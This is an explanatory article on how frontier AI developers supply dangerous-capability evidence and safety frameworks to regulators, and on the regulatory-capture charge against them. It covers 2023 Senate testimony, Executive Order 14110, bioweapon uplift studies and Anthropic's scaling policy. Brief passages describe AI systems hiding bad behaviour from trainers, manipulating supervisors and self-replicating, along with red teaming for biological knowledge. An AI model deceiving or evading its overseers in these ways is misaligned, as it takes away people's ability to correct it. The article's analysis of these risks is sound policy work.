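# Frontier AI developers as suppliers of risk evidence and safety standards to regulators

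## Why a cautious developer would bring evidence and rules to regulators, and why critics distrust it

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They supply much of what governments know about the dangers of those models. A developer runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something harmful, such as give substantial help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. It reports the results in a system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards at release. The leading developers have also published safety frameworks, policies that specify which capabilities a company tests for and which safeguards each level of capability requires. Since 2023, several of them have asked legislatures for binding rules.

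Supporters expect a company that leads the field and takes its dangers seriously to bring evidence and rules to regulators. Critics call this regulatory capture or safety-washing. In regulatory capture, rules or regulators serve the regulated industry, or its leading firms, at the public's expense. Safety-washing means presenting statements, research or voluntary rules as safety work when they change little in what a company does.

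### Karnofsky's deployment problem

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described what he called the deployment problem. A company believes it will soon be able to build AI powerful enough to transform science and the economy. If it moves too fast, it may release a system with aims nobody intended and cause a global disaster. If it waits, someone less careful may release such a system first. Karnofsky called these dangers action risk and inaction risk, and compared the situation to a race through a minefield where one explosion would endanger every runner.

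The danger is also hard to measure. Training that penalises bad behaviour may teach a system to hide it until humans can no longer intervene, so a product can behave well enough to sell and still be dangerous. Karnofsky thought the situation would remain alarming even if safety added only about 10% to the work, because some of the many competitors would skip that extra work.

He worked through an answer using two invented organisations. "Magma" is an AI company that could build transformative AI within a year, and has six months to two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable. The International AI Agency, or "IAIA", tracks AI projects and acts against dangerous ones. It could be anything from a private nonprofit to a treaty-backed agency.

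Magma's first job is to make its own systems safe. Its second is to show others the danger, for example by demonstrating that AI systems exploit security holes or manipulate their supervisors. It shares safety techniques with everyone, but demonstrates what the strongest systems can do only to parties it considers cautious, since an impressive demonstration may spur a careless rival to hurry. It keeps the model's weights, the trained parameters that amount to the model itself, inside the company.

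Rules follow in stages. Researchers develop tests for whether a system is dangerous, and the leading companies promise not to build or deploy one that fails. Employees and investors then press newer companies to promise the same. Eventually governments write the principles into regulations and treaties and monitor everyone, including projects that use huge amounts of computing power and have volunteered nothing about their safety practices. Karnofsky suggested that IAIA might require any system above a certain capability to do at least as well in safety testing as if its developer had used the best techniques from Magma or anyone else. In 2022 he thought the useful work was developing monitoring methods and tests and helping people gain experience, rather than setting up a regulator straight away.

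Magma's commercial success is part of this plan. Karnofsky hoped that cautious companies would release safe systems first, attract customers and money through their reputation for safety, and use those resources to stay ahead. A rule that slows Magma's rivals therefore serves both the plan and Magma's shareholders, and an observer cannot tell from the rule alone which one Magma meant to serve.

Karnofsky assumed that Magma, the developer, and IAIA, the regulator, were both "good actors", in their conduct as well as their intentions, and that each saw the other that way. He called this setup rosy. Without it, outsiders cannot easily tell selective sharing from ordinary secrecy, because a company that withholds a test result to keep it from careless rivals looks the same as one that withholds it out of embarrassment. A company that promises to stop if its system fails a test may also have helped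 decide how hard the test is. If Magma's best technique becomes the legal minimum, Magma already complies and its competitors have to catch up. Someone also has to judge which developers are cautious enough to receive sensitive information, and Karnofsky did not say how. He did recognise the bias involved, and warned that a company could easily persuade itself that its own systems were safer than everyone else's. The regulator can also give Magma good reason to disclose less, by leaking what Magma discloses or using it only to punish the company.

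### Why regulators depend on developers, and when to believe them

Real regulators have less to work with than IAIA because the developer holds the model. Officials can use the public version like any customer, but it refuses many dangerous requests. To find out what the model could do for a determined attacker, they usually need a version without those safeguards, preferably before release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with developers. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025), also evaluates advanced models.

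Testing also takes computing power, because evaluators may have to run a large model many times over long tasks. It takes specialists too, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, observes in an essay on AI and regulatory capture that developers compete hard for them. R Street argues that lawmakers have to rely on industry expertise when they draft rules because the models are so complex. Companies can then settle the details in their own favour, such as the legal categories that decide which developers bear the cost. This argument is plausible but theoretical, and the essay offers no measurements of any agency's staff or equipment.

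A source can be accurate even when regulators depend on it. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied when a decision-maker can learn the truth from people with a stake in the decision. They considered verifiable information, which a party can withhold but cannot falsify. Even a single interested source may be enough if the decision-maker is sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and the source's preferences.

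A regulator's suspicion can lead a developer to disclose even bad results. Suppose a regulator knows that a developer ran ten safety tests but sees only seven results. The regulator assumes that the other three were bad, since the developer would have shown good ones. The developer therefore gains by revealing the best of the three, and then the next best, until only the worst remains and hiding it achieves nothing. This reasoning fails if the regulator does not know how many tests the developer ran.

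Milgrom and Roberts found that a less well-informed decision-maker cannot generally rely on competing parties to expose one another, though competition helps when their interests are sufficiently opposed. AI developers disagree on some matters, such as restrictions on open-weight models, whose published parameters let anyone run or modify them. On other matters, such as legal liability, they may all want the same thing, and a regulator would then learn little more from five companies than from one.

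Much of what developers tell officials cannot be verified. A chief executive's statement that the next model could help an amateur make a weapon is only an assertion. A test result is stronger evidence if the developer supplies the tasks, the number of attempts, the comparison group, and enough access for someone else to repeat the test. A percentage in a system card falls between the two because it is precise, but an outsider without the same version of the model cannot confirm it.

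An independent audit can help here. An outside body can check whether a developer follows its safety framework, or whether the framework is adequate. A developer can pass the first check even if its framework is poor. The value of either check also depends on the auditor's access to records and on whether the auditor needs the developer's goodwill to win its next contract.

In *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, Sanchirico modelled evidence that costs a party more or less to produce depending on how it has behaved. For example, a developer that ran safety tests can hand over months of detailed logs for much less than a developer that skipped them would spend faking the logs. A regulator that demands the logs therefore rewards testing. The evidence need not be impossible to forge, and Sanchirico concluded that unforgeable evidence is unlikely to be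 the best choice even where it exists.

A developer's financial interest in a claim also matters when judging it. A developer loses sales if it reports a failure in its own model and delays the release, but it may gain sales by warning about a competitor's model. That possible gain is a reason to check the warning, though it does not make the warning false. Warnings about a developer's own product are harder to judge because they invite regulation but also make the product look powerful to investors and customers.

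### The theory behind the critics' case

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. An industry may want four things from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products (or in favour of complementary ones), and price-fixing. Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to seek control of entry, because newcomers would otherwise share in whatever it obtained. His example was the American quotas on oil imports, which cost the public some $5 billion a year in higher prices. The industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash just as attractive, but existing refiners would have had to share the cash with every new one.

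Stigler also studied limits on trucks, which are closer to a safety rule. By the early 1930s every US state limited the size and weight of trucks, and there was a public reason for this, since heavy trucks damage roads. Stigler found that states with better highways did allow heavier trucks, but also that limits were tighter where railways were more exposed to competition from trucks. Texas and Louisiana set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Highway quality, the railways' exposure to competition and the number of trucks on farms, whose owners wanted generous limits, together accounted for about half the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks.

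Later writers have qualified the theory. An essay in ProMarket, fifty years on, values Stigler's article but holds that he overclaimed in its most famous line. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the less absolute position of the economist Sam Peltzman, who accepts that a rule can do real good for health or safety and still favour large firms. For example, established drug companies can more easily afford to prove that a new medicine is safe and effective than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make American banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to leave the market. If Peltzman is right, large developers could benefit from a rule without having invented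 the AI danger it addresses, and proving that the danger is real would not answer the charge of capture.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle explained how such rules find political support. Baptists support laws that close bars on Sundays because they object to drinking, and bootleggers support them because the closures send them customers. When Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s, he was surprised that some industry representatives feared he would succeed in removing costly rules. R Street casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and established developers as the bootleggers, and accepts that many of the advocates are sincere. Magma would be both, since it believes in the rule and profits from it.

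A company can profit from a rule even when the rule costs it money. Raising rivals' costs means supporting a rule that costs the supporter something but costs its competitors proportionally more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, analysed a market with one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. When the small firms' costs go up they produce less, and the price rises. The dominant firm gains, even if it sells no more than before, when the price rises by more than its own average cost. If the measure leaves demand unchanged, the condition is:

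ΔAC < ΔMC ÷ (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × εₛ))

Here ΔAC is the increase in the dominant firm's average cost, and ΔMC is the increase in what it costs the small firms to produce one more unit. σ is the dominant firm's market share, ε measures how strongly customers cut their purchases when the price rises, and εₛ measures how strongly the small firms expand their output. With a market share of one half and both ε and εₛ equal to 1, the divisor is 3. A rule that adds $3 to the small firms' cost per unit then raises the dominant firm's profit as long as it adds less than $1 to that firm's own cost per unit. If customers cut their purchases sharply when prices rise, the gain shrinks towards zero. Salop and Scheffman note that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the leader, and a law copied from the leader's own safety framework could have nearly the same effect.

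Wendy Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, described a different route to influence, information capture, in which a participant gains control over regulatory decisions by being the main source or heaviest supplier of technical information. She wrote about American environmental rules and focused on the volume of information. An agency must consider everything participants submit, and the law does not require submissions to be short or readable. A well-funded company can keep sending comments, memoranda and petitions until groups with less money can't keep up, and the agency hears mostly from one side. Wagner argued that this can happen even when officials try to resist it, and even when the company does not intend to manipulate anyone. With frontier AI, scarcity is also a problem, because only the developer has data on some questions.

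One of Wagner's remedies would let the maker of a safer product petition the Environmental Protection Agency for stricter regulation of a more hazardous competitor. The two companies would contest the facts at a hearing, and each would have a strong incentive to find evidence that officials might miss. In Karnofsky's scenario, Magma's help to IAIA in tracking dangerous projects is a little like such a petition, but the rival does not get a hearing.

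### Two opposite charges, and a worked example

Critics accuse developers of obtaining rules that shut out rivals, and also of obtaining rules too weak to matter. Avoiding costs could be the motive for the second, since R Street suggests that some companies take part in rule-making because they expect costlier rules if they stay away. Weak federal rules benefit a developer more if they pre-empt, or displace, state laws. A federal floor lets stricter state rules stand, but a weak federal ceiling frees the developer from those too.

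Evidence that a rule demands nothing usually counts against the charge that it will drive companies out of business, and vice versa. The exception is a rule that requires a lot of paperwork but very little safety. A small company may be unable to afford the paperwork, while a large one can comply without changing what it does.

The way a safety law is drafted can determine how heavily it burdens small developers. Suppose a law requires every developer to test its models, publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit, at a fixed cost of $5 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a firm with $500 million in revenue and 10% for a firm with $50 million. If both firms normally make a profit of 10% on revenue, the large firm's profit falls from $50 million to $45 million, and the small firm's falls from $5 million to zero.

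This is the usual argument that safety rules protect incumbents, but the large firm does not gain automatically. A fixed cost does not raise the cost of serving one more customer, so it does not raise prices in the way Salop and Scheffman's formula describes. It can help the large firm only by driving small firms out or discouraging new ones, which Salop and Scheffman also discuss. To recover its own $5 million at a 10% margin, the large firm would need $50 million in new sales, which is the small firm's entire revenue. If it keeps 50 cents of each extra dollar of sales, because additional customers cost little to serve, it needs $10 million.

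Now exempt firms with revenue below $500 million. The table adds a third invented firm, with revenue of $10 billion.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as a share of revenue, with exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | 0% |
| $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The small firm now pays nothing, and a large firm that supports the rule accepts a cost that its smallest rivals avoid. The charge that the large firm wants to shut out start-ups therefore fails on these numbers. A narrower version of the charge still holds, because the $500 million firm bears twenty times the relative burden of the $10 billion firm. The rule also penalizes growth, since a firm that grows from $499 million to $500 million takes on a $5 million bill.

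The exemption strengthens the opposite criticism. Karnofsky worried about careless competitors, and a start-up with rich investors and hardly any revenue could be one. A compute threshold applies a rule once training exceeds a set number of operations, such as 10^26. It would cover that start-up if it trained a large enough model, but the start-up would then have to pay for compliance with little income.

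Stigler's theory would fit the law with or without an exemption for small developers. He noted that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, and that under the original oil quotas the smallest refiners received 11.4% of their daily input while the largest received 3.8%. The theory helps identify who might gain from a rule, but proving capture also requires evidence that a company's influence moved the rule away from the public interest.

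## Warnings to the US Senate and the first federal reporting rule, 2023

On 16 May 2023, half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before the US Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Senator John Kennedy invited him to propose rules, and he proposed three, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. A new agency would license AI projects above a certain scale of capability and could revoke their licences. Models would have to pass specific tests before release, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet. Independent experts would audit whether a model met the standards.

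Kennedy then asked whether OpenAI's Altman would be qualified to administer such rules. Altman, who had proposed a licensing scheme minutes earlier, replied that he loved his current job, but offered to recommend qualified people to run the agency and to send a long list of capabilities worth testing for.

Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that a compute threshold would be the easiest way to decide which systems a law should cover. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. Start-ups, researchers and open-source projects with less capable models would face lighter rules. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the models of 2023 did not need a licensing agency, but he wanted one as developers approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He thought oversight should concentrate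 on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, as GeekWire reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023). For OpenAI, his proposals would therefore mainly affect products it had not yet built.

Altman asked for less in writing than in his spoken remarks. His written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) suggested "a combination of licensing or registration requirements", along with testing before release and publication of the results. A government can refuse a model under a licensing system, but under registration alone it only learns that the model exists.

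Several senators liked the idea of an agency. The law firm Pillsbury listed the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and the Republican Lindsey Graham as supporters. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, wanted to regulate the uses of AI, so the large companies at the hearing disagreed about what to regulate.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, appeared before the same subcommittee on 25 July. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) he focused on dangers he expected within two to three years, especially in biology. Some steps in making a biological weapon require specialist knowledge that is not available on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic had found that current models could supply some of that knowledge, though "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, Amodei saw a substantial risk that, unless developers put appropriate guardrails in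 place, models would be able to fill in all the missing pieces by 2025 or 2026. This could greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a large-scale attack.

Beyond reports, Amodei wanted every new model to pass a battery of safety tests during development and again before release, as cars and aircraft do. He suggested the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, as overseer, and asked Congress to fund research on testing because the science was at an early stage. He also wanted tighter control of the supply chain, from chip-making machines to the servers that hold finished models, with strict security standards for companies such as his own. He accepted that the tests might slow AI development substantially and that a slowdown might be necessary.

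### The tests behind the biological warning

The day after the hearing, Anthropic described the evidence in general terms in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). In red teaming, testers act as attackers. Over six months, biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours trying to get dangerous information out of an Anthropic model. The version they tested lacked the public product's monitoring and enforcement tools. The model sometimes produced accurate, detailed knowledge at an expert's level. This was infrequent in most areas but not all, and larger models did better. Anthropic judged the effect on a malicious user's abilities to be "likely small today, but growing relatively fast".

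Anthropic had brought in Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, for this work. Gryphon's executive chair, Rocco Casagrande, described the method in December 2023 in his statement for a Senate forum, *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD* (2023). His team wrote several dozen questions about the knowledge a weapon-maker would need. They asked each question at least ten times because a language model can answer differently each time. The models answered almost all the questions correctly at least some of the time, and a few critical ones nearly every time.

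Gryphon and the developers also measured the trend by testing versions that imitated models from several months or a year earlier, asking them more than a dozen questions 10,000 times. The older versions did significantly worse. This comparison is the clearest public basis for Amodei's extrapolation. It supports expecting later models to answer more of the questions correctly, but it does not show how many correct answers a novice needs or whether a novice could act on them in a laboratory.

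Casagrande acknowledged that the questions alone could not establish whether the knowledge was enough to enable an attack, or whether a search engine or a library would have served as well. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, had worked with Gryphon on a small experiment in which teams planned an attack on paper, some with a language model and some with only the internet. In preliminary results, teams with a model did significantly better on the operational side of the plan, but not on the science. Casagrande called the lack of any sufficiently large comparison a major shortcoming. He also thought that models that could truly aid misuse might exist as early as 2024, sooner than Amodei had told the Senate.

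Anthropic kept the questions, the scores and the list of risky topics private because it considered the details highly sensitive. This was a reasonable concern, since a public list of what a model answers well would also help an attacker. Amodei offered senators a private briefing and told them that the officials and research institutes he had already briefed all found the results disquieting. A briefing would have given senators more detail, but the information would still have come from Anthropic. Casagrande's account corroborates the outline of the tests, though Anthropic had hired his firm to run them and nobody outside the project could repeat them. Anthropic called for new, impartial third parties to do this kind of testing.

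By July, Anthropic had changed how it trained its public model and added filters to catch dangerous exchanges. Its warning still applied to developers who had not taken these steps, and to open-weight models. Anthropic suspected that if developers released sufficiently capable open-weight models, bad actors could adapt them to extract harmful capabilities.

### From voluntary commitments to Executive Order 14110

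Four days before Amodei testified, the White House announced promises from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies committed in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) to internal and external red teaming, including for biological and cyber risks. Promises that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful overall than anything already on the market, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. The full text, which Digital Watch reproduces in *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023), also commits the companies to share information about dangerous capabilities with governments, publish safety evaluations where responsible, and guard unreleased model weights. The promise about weights applied only until a model's release, so Meta could sign it and continue publishing its models.

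The companies intended the promises to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. At the July hearing, subcommittee chair Richard Blumenthal praised the promises as a start but called them "unspecific and unenforceable", according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). He wanted a licensing regime for high-risk AI development and a regulator with real enforcement power. Eight more companies signed up in September, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented the commitments as a bridge to government action.

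President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents certain powers over private industry for national defence. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models", broadly meaning large general-purpose models that could threaten security. The reports had to cover training activities, who held the model weights, how companies protected the weights, and safety test results.

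Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the reporting duty applied to any model trained using more than 10^26 operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as genetic sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report it. Such a cluster would take just under twelve days to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical maximum speed, and about five weeks at a third of that speed. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the general threshold, so the rule probably applied at first to companies' plans rather than to any model on sale.

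Until NIST issued guidance, the reporting rule required companies to hand over the results of any red teaming they had conducted on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. This left a gap, because a company that had run no such tests had no results to report. Officials therefore could not count on the pressure to disclose that Milgrom and Roberts described, and developers that did more testing would disclose more.

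In May, Altman gave self-replication as his example of a dangerous capability. The companies promised in July to examine it, and it appeared in the order in October. This sequence suggests, but does not prove, that OpenAI put it there. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had made a preliminary assessment of GPT-4's ability to act autonomously before the model's release, and officials could have taken the idea from that work.

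The order contained much less than the two chief executives had requested.

| Request to the Senate | Who made it | Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for the most capable models | Altman | No licence |
| Tests that a model must pass before release | Altman and Amodei | Reports of test results, with no pass mark |
| Independent audits | Altman and Amodei | Work on guidance for auditing, with no duty on developers to undergo an audit |
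| Publication of test results | Altman | Reports to the government only |
| A central role for NIST | Amodei | NIST to write testing guidelines, but not to approve models |
| Security standards for stored models | Amodei | A duty to report the protections in place |

Officials also added measures that neither man had proposed in his written testimony. The order sought reports from American cloud companies when foreign customers trained large models on their machines. It set up a screening framework for firms that sell synthetic DNA, and directed agencies that fund life-science research to require grant recipients to buy from compliant suppliers. Screening could work even if every developer's safeguards failed, because an attacker who had learned everything from a chatbot might still need to buy genetic material. The lower biological threshold also covered a different kind of tool from the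 chatbots Anthropic had tested.

Other provisions would have made the government less dependent on developers for evidence. The order told the Energy Department to build its own tools for evaluating biological, nuclear and other threats, and the Department of Homeland Security to assess how AI might help people make such weapons. It told the Pentagon to commission a biosecurity study from the National Academies, the country's senior scientific advisory body. But it also told the Energy Department and Homeland Security to consult private AI laboratories, among others. The order did not restrict open-weight models, but it asked the Commerce Department to hold a public consultation on their risks and benefits.

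President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the first federal reporting rule for frontier models after less than fifteen months. He could do this without a vote because Congress had never written the rule into a statute. AGORA, a database of AI policy, now lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

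### How the biological forecast has held up

The two to three years in Amodei's warning ended between July 2025 and July 2026. The first studies of "uplift", the extra help a model gives beyond other sources, were done well before then and are now mainly of historical interest. In January 2024, RAND reported no statistically significant difference in viability between attack plans that teams wrote with a language model and plans written with the internet alone. The same month, OpenAI reported a test on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, in which GPT-4 produced small gains that were not statistically significant. Both studies used models from 2023 and assessed only written work.

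By early 2025 the evidence had changed a little. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* described a small controlled study in which its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model gave novices some uplift in planning. Even the best plan by a participant using the model contained critical mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. Casagrande's suggestion that models might truly aid misuse within a year therefore looks too early, at least for novices.

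A laboratory trial by the research organisation Active Site provided more direct evidence. Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models from mid-2025 or with the internet only, and published the results in February 2026. The main endpoint was completing a core sequence of laboratory tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group did. With two groups of about equal size, that is roughly four people in the AI group and five in the internet group.

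So few people finished that the trial could have detected only a very large effect. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size had an 80% chance of finding a significant difference only if AI more than tripled the completion rate. The researchers later pooled the results of the individual tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a reduction of about a quarter) to 2.62 times. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it does not rule out a smaller increase in success that could matter across millions of users.

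Meanwhile, developers were making decisions that seemed to support the opposite view. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, also as a precaution, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. In June 2026 Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 reported that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

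These decisions are weaker evidence than they may seem, because a company that cannot rule out a danger has not shown that it exists, and each company judged its own model against a threshold it wrote itself. The Mythos 5 finding also concerns attackers who already have money and expertise, while Amodei had warned about a wider range of people gaining the ability.

The forecast is even harder to check because Amodei was describing models without adequate guardrails. The leading developers had added guardrails by 2025, so the absence of an attack would not refute him. A fair test would give novices a 2026 model with its safeguards removed and measure what they could do in a laboratory, using harmless substitutes for dangerous organisms. Nobody had published such a test by October 2026. On the present evidence, Amodei was right that models would gain much more of the relevant knowledge, but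 the claim that this knowledge would let many more people carry out an attack remains unproven.

### The capture charge of 2023

In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. He thought lobbyists were using that fear to argue for laws that would badly damage open-source developers. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, of attempting regulatory capture, and predicted that a few companies would control AI if they succeeded.

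Ng and LeCun also signed a joint statement organised by the Mozilla Foundation and published the day after Biden's order. So did Julien Chaumond, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. The signatories accepted that people can misuse open models but argued that the same is true of closed ones, and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They also argued that hasty regulation could concentrate power and harm competition.

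The critics had interests too. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, Hugging Face depended on a supply of open-weight models, and Ng invested in AI start-ups.

Even so, licensing would have been harder on open-weight developers. If an agency withdraws a licence, a company that runs the model on its own servers can switch it off, but a developer that has published its weights cannot recall the copies. Altman's promise of lighter rules covered only open-source models below the capability threshold, so a competitor would have needed a licence to publish a model as strong as OpenAI's. Anthropic's secrecy about its biological tests also put open-weight developers at a disadvantage, because they could not examine the evidence for restricting them.

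Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the existential threat, a departure that did not fit the idea of a big-tech conspiracy. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the professors who testified beside Amodei in July, had also signed a public statement on extinction risk along with the heads of the AI companies. Their support makes it unlikely that the companies invented the fear to sell products, but it isn't evidence against Peltzman's version of the theory, which doesn't assume that the danger was invented.

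The outcome is a stronger reply to the accusation that developers wanted regulation to keep rivals out. Congress never enacted licensing. The executive order that came instead required companies to file reports only above a threshold that start-ups were unlikely to reach, and it did not restrict open-weight models. If keeping rivals out was the developers' aim, they failed, though their failure doesn't show that they never tried. The accusation continued after the licensing proposal failed. In autumn 2026, *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, published in The American Conservative, traced what it regarded as an effort to protect incumbents back to Amodei's 2023 testimony.

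By May 2025, Altman had changed his position. He told senators that month that America needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", which Fortune (2025) contrasted with his call for a licensing agency two years earlier. If OpenAI saw licensing as its best protection against competitors, it had little reason to stop asking for it, unless it had concluded that Congress would never agree. It also had little reason to stop if it thought licensing was necessary for safety, because its models were becoming more capable.

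## Company safety frameworks as models for law

On 19 September 2023, eight weeks after Amodei testified to the Senate, Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company promised to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model could do something dangerous, such as help people make biological weapons. Each set of safeguards formed an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined until it knew more about the models they would cover.

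Anthropic hoped that competitors would adopt policies similar to its own, and that these would become industry standards or inform legislation, as it recalled when it announced a rewritten version of its policy (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That same month, at an international AI summit in Seoul, all three joined other companies in promising governments that they would publish frameworks and define which risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those limits. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

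Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, attributes much of the spread of such good practices to recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the new employee to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and the Seoul promises are a simpler explanation for many of the later frameworks.

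Lawmakers then took up the idea of safety frameworks, and California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice all call for them. Anthropic says only that the voluntary standards helped to inform these rules. Williams and Freund go further in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, and describe company frameworks as a foundation for regulation.

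### How a framework works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, includes a threshold for automated research, which covers AI systems that could do the work of large teams of leading researchers or dramatically speed it up. For now, Anthropic assesses only research on AI, partly because faster AI progress could bring on every other danger sooner.

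Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, provided that AI's own contribution to research plausibly explains a substantial part of the change and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

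Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, which together give a ninefold improvement. A company progressing at double speed would then achieve an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in one year, rather than an 18-fold one. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace, because progress also depends on other things.

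In August 2026 Anthropic reported that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the factor-of-two threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is probably much smaller than the error in any such estimate.

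On 10 November Anthropic told investors, in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. A day earlier, it had reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. It also makes sense to count expectations, because the research behind a faster trend is already over by the time the trend is visible. But Anthropic has not published its forecasts, so outsiders cannot check a judgement based on them.

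Crossing the threshold calls for safeguards, which Anthropic divides into its own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. The company plans ambitious security research, central records of all critical development work, and AI systems that search those records for threats from employees or from other AI systems. It also planned to become better at finding jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reported that, by the company's own comparison, an automated system had achieved this for its biological weapons filters almost three months early.

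Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are much harder to satisfy than its own plans. Under them, a developer should be able to show, with a strong argument, that even a group backed by a powerful state could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. The argument should also cover malicious employees, including the chief executive, and the possibility that the model has acquired dangerous goals. Anthropic's own plans mostly list things the company will do, so it could complete everything on the list and still be unable to show that its models are secure.

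Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who appoint some of the directors, must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models being dangerous too. The same two people propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Trust.

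Outsiders have a smaller role. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, without judging the results. Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report if the report omits important information and covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold. The Trust can also ask for a review. The November announcement might not trigger the mandatory review, because Anthropic based the announcement on future models and did not find that an existing model had crossed the threshold.

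### Turning a framework into law

A legislature can require each developer to publish a framework and follow it, leaving the company to decide what the framework contains. Alternatively, the legislature can require developers to meet a standard that somebody else has written.

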